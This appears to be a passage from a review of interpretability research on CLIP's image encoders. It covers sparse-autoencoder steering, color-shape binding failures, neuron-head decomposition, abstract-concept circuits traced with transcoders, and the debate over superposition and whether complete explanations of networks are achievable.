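A direct way to test a feature is to turn it up and see what the model does. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports such tests on CLIP ViT-B/32. The researchers set one SAE feature to a high value in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for a list of words changed. If $P_w$ is the probability of word $w$ before the change and $\tilde P_w$ the probability after it, the feature's steerability amounts to

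$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{images}}\sum_w\left(\tilde P_w-P_w\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of images. A feature that moves all the probability to one new word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1. The researchers counted features above 0.1 as steerable, which roughly means that they point to fewer than ten words.

In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 were, and about 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word. One feature made CLIP answer "dragon". About the same share of neurons were steerable, and a single steerable neuron can be as powerful as a feature, but features cover more words because there are far more of them. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could steer CLIP toward about 550 of 5,000 words and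 the neurons toward about 50.

This measure isn't well suited to simple features. An edge detector that contributes to a thousand objects should have little effect on any one word, and the list may have no word for what it detects. The researchers mention both as possible reasons why some features failed, and add that some features may work only together with others. Forcing a feature to a high value in every patch also gives the later layers a strange input, as if the picture contained the same edge everywhere. For an early feature, measuring the effect on the features of the next few layers would be more informative.

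A feature closely tied to a colour can affect CLIP's judgement of something else. CLIP uses blonde hair as evidence of a person's gender, and suppressing features for blondeness made it better at classifying gender in photographs of celebrities.

The SAEs may also explain why edits to the middle layers worked best. They use few features to describe the class token in early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7. If the class token starts to receive most of its information there, an edit in the middle layers may come after the object features have formed but in time to keep their information from reaching the class token.

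### Which colour goes with which shape?

To recognise a green square, a model must detect both properties and link them to the same object, which is known as binding. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for the cause of CLIP's binding failures. They showed ViT-L/14 a picture of a red square and a green circle, and mapped which patches matched a text. For "a green circle", the map highlighted the circle. For "a green square", which wasn't in the picture, it highlighted both objects.

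The maps come from the last MLP layer, and CLIP's output doesn't use that layer's patch tokens. The maps may show where related information lies, but they can't show what caused CLIP's score for the text.

The researchers suspected that CLIP confuses properties because single neurons respond to several of them. To test this, they made 500 drawings of one to five objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 drawings with the strongest response and calculated the share $a_j$ of each property, such as red or square, among all the properties in those drawings. They then looked for neurons whose shares had low entropy, meaning that they respond to only a few properties. One such neuron, in layer 16, responds most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink, and another, in layer 22, to circles, pentagons and objects in the middle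 of the picture.

These examples show that some neurons in CLIP's later layers respond to a mixture of colours, shapes and positions. (As in Dorszewski and colleagues' survey, the neurons are single coordinates of the MLP outputs.) To link the mixtures to binding, they took the 1,000 neurons with the lowest entropy and measured how much two properties overlap in them:

$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_i\frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1}+a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_j a^{(i)}_{f_j}}$$

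Pairs with a high $S$ tended to lie closer together in CLIP's output, and a simple classifier confused them more often. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call the correlation weak, but the measure has a more basic flaw. Each neuron's two shares sum to 1, so the denominator is always 1 and $S$ simply adds the shares across neurons. Two neurons that each respond equally to red and square give $S=2$. One neuron that responds only to red and another that responds only to square also give $S=2$, although nothing overlaps. Multiplying each neuron's two shares before adding would give 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

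The study therefore doesn't show that mixed neurons cause binding errors. CLIP could make these errors even if every property had a neuron that responded to nothing else. If the image vector encoded only that red, green, a square and a circle are present, the vector would be the same for both pictures in the two-token example.

### One neuron, several paths

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* splits the output of CLIP's ResNet encoders into neuron-head pairs. Let $z_{i,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, $a_i^h$ the attention that head $h$ gives to that position, and $w_{n,h}$ a fixed vector from the model's weights. The contribution of the neuron through that head is

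$$r_{n,h}=\Bigl(\sum_i a_i^h\,z_{i,n}\Bigr)\,w_{n,h}$$

A single direction describes a neuron-head pair so well because the direction $w_{n,h}$ stays the same from image to image, even though the attention changes. A whole neuron adds up several such directions in proportions that vary with the image, so the same neuron can contribute to different concepts in different images.

A fairly small share of the pairs accounts for most of the model's accuracy on ImageNet. When the researchers kept the most important 20% and fixed the rest at their averages, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave an accuracy nearly 38 percentage points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons.

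The verbal descriptions of the pairs are messier than the pictures suggest. The pair that responds mainly to butterflies on clothing has a direction whose strongest components are "butterfly", minus "roses", plus "grizzlies". The method can separate what a butterfly neuron contributes to different concepts, but it can't show which edges and colours made the neuron respond. Finding those would require tracing the convolutional weights back through the network, as the Circuits team did in InceptionV1.

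### From fire to anger

Some concepts have no appearance of their own, but images can still convey them. An icon with a red face and flames, for example, conveys anger. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 connects such an icon to the word "angry". They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words and used a language model to list the colours, shapes, objects and written words in them.

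The researchers used transcoders instead of SAEs, so their features approximate each MLP's computation as well as describing its output. For each icon, they traced every positive contribution back from the target word. To measure each feature's importance, they assigned the word a credit of 1 and divided it among the features that feed into the word, in proportion to their contributions. They then divided each feature's credit among earlier features in the same way.

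Features for colours, shapes and other perceptual properties had the largest share of the credit in every layer. The share for objects, written words and abstract ideas grew gradually with depth. Some paths contained only simple properties, while others ran mainly through objects. For icons that spell out the target word, the path instead went from simple properties to text. In one example, the path to "bang" went from black strokes through brightness and cartoons to a font.

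Most of the credit was in the early and middle layers, with peaks at layers 0–1 and 4–5. This is partly a result of the method, which gives early features credit from everything after them, even if their direct contribution is small. For example, suppose an early, a middle and a late feature directly contribute 20%, 30% and 50% to a word. If the late feature gets half its input from each of the other two, and the middle feature gets all of its input from the early one, then the early feature has a credit of 1, the middle one 0.55 and the late one 0.5.

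The interventions are more convincing. Ding and colleagues added fairly strong random noise to features on the most important paths. When the noisy features carried half the credit, the probability of the right word fell to about a seventh. The same noise on matched random features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. In a separate test, they kept the circuit and removed everything else. Restoring the 3% to 4% of outside features chosen for their high activation brought the word's score nearly back to normal. A random circuit of the same size did not recover the score even with all the outside features restored. The circuits are evidently necessary for the answer but not sufficient.

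Of these studies, this one comes closest to tracing a concept in CLIP from simple properties to a word, but the individual steps are uncertain. Each transcoder uses 1,024 features at a time to rebuild an output of 768 numbers, so the circuit may depend on which of many possible sets of features the transcoder learned. The researchers also trained the transcoders on ImageNet photographs, which look quite different from icons. Because they averaged activations over patches, their circuits can't show whether the red belongs to the face or to the flames.

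The labels come from correlations between a feature's activity and the words listed for each icon. A feature labelled "fire" might respond to orange, to pointed shapes or to flames themselves. Adding noise to the feature would disrupt the answer in all three cases.

### Is a complete account possible?

All these circuits leave something out, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He points to AI models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and to the need to investigate cases of unwanted behaviour. A year earlier, *A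 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific problems.

Two of the leading teams no longer prioritize full accounts of how a network works. Their decisions are mostly about large language models and which work is urgent, so they don't show that a full account of a network as small as CLIP's image encoder is impossible.

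*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors at OpenAI, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. One neuron seemed to mix two unrelated objects, cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that both share. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it.

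He also reports that almost all the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, even though the model's size and training data stay the same. He thinks researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of training SAEs to replace them.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports another objection, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something quite different in combination. In CLIP too, even if we knew that one neuron detects V shapes and another detects orange, we would still have to find out what the later layers do when both are active.

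Later studies of language models support parts of both positions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But an explanation built from readable neurons can still be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, though they were a smaller share of its total.

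The low faithfulness of CLIP's neuron circuits in the residual replacement paper may not count against Cammarata's claim, because the paper appears to use single coordinates of the residual stream as its neurons, while his claim is about neurons that come after a non-linear function. The convolutional neurons in CLIP's ResNets are of this kind. An easy way to test his idea on CLIP would be to re-examine the ones that Goh and colleagues judged polysemantic, looking for a shared contour, colour or texture.
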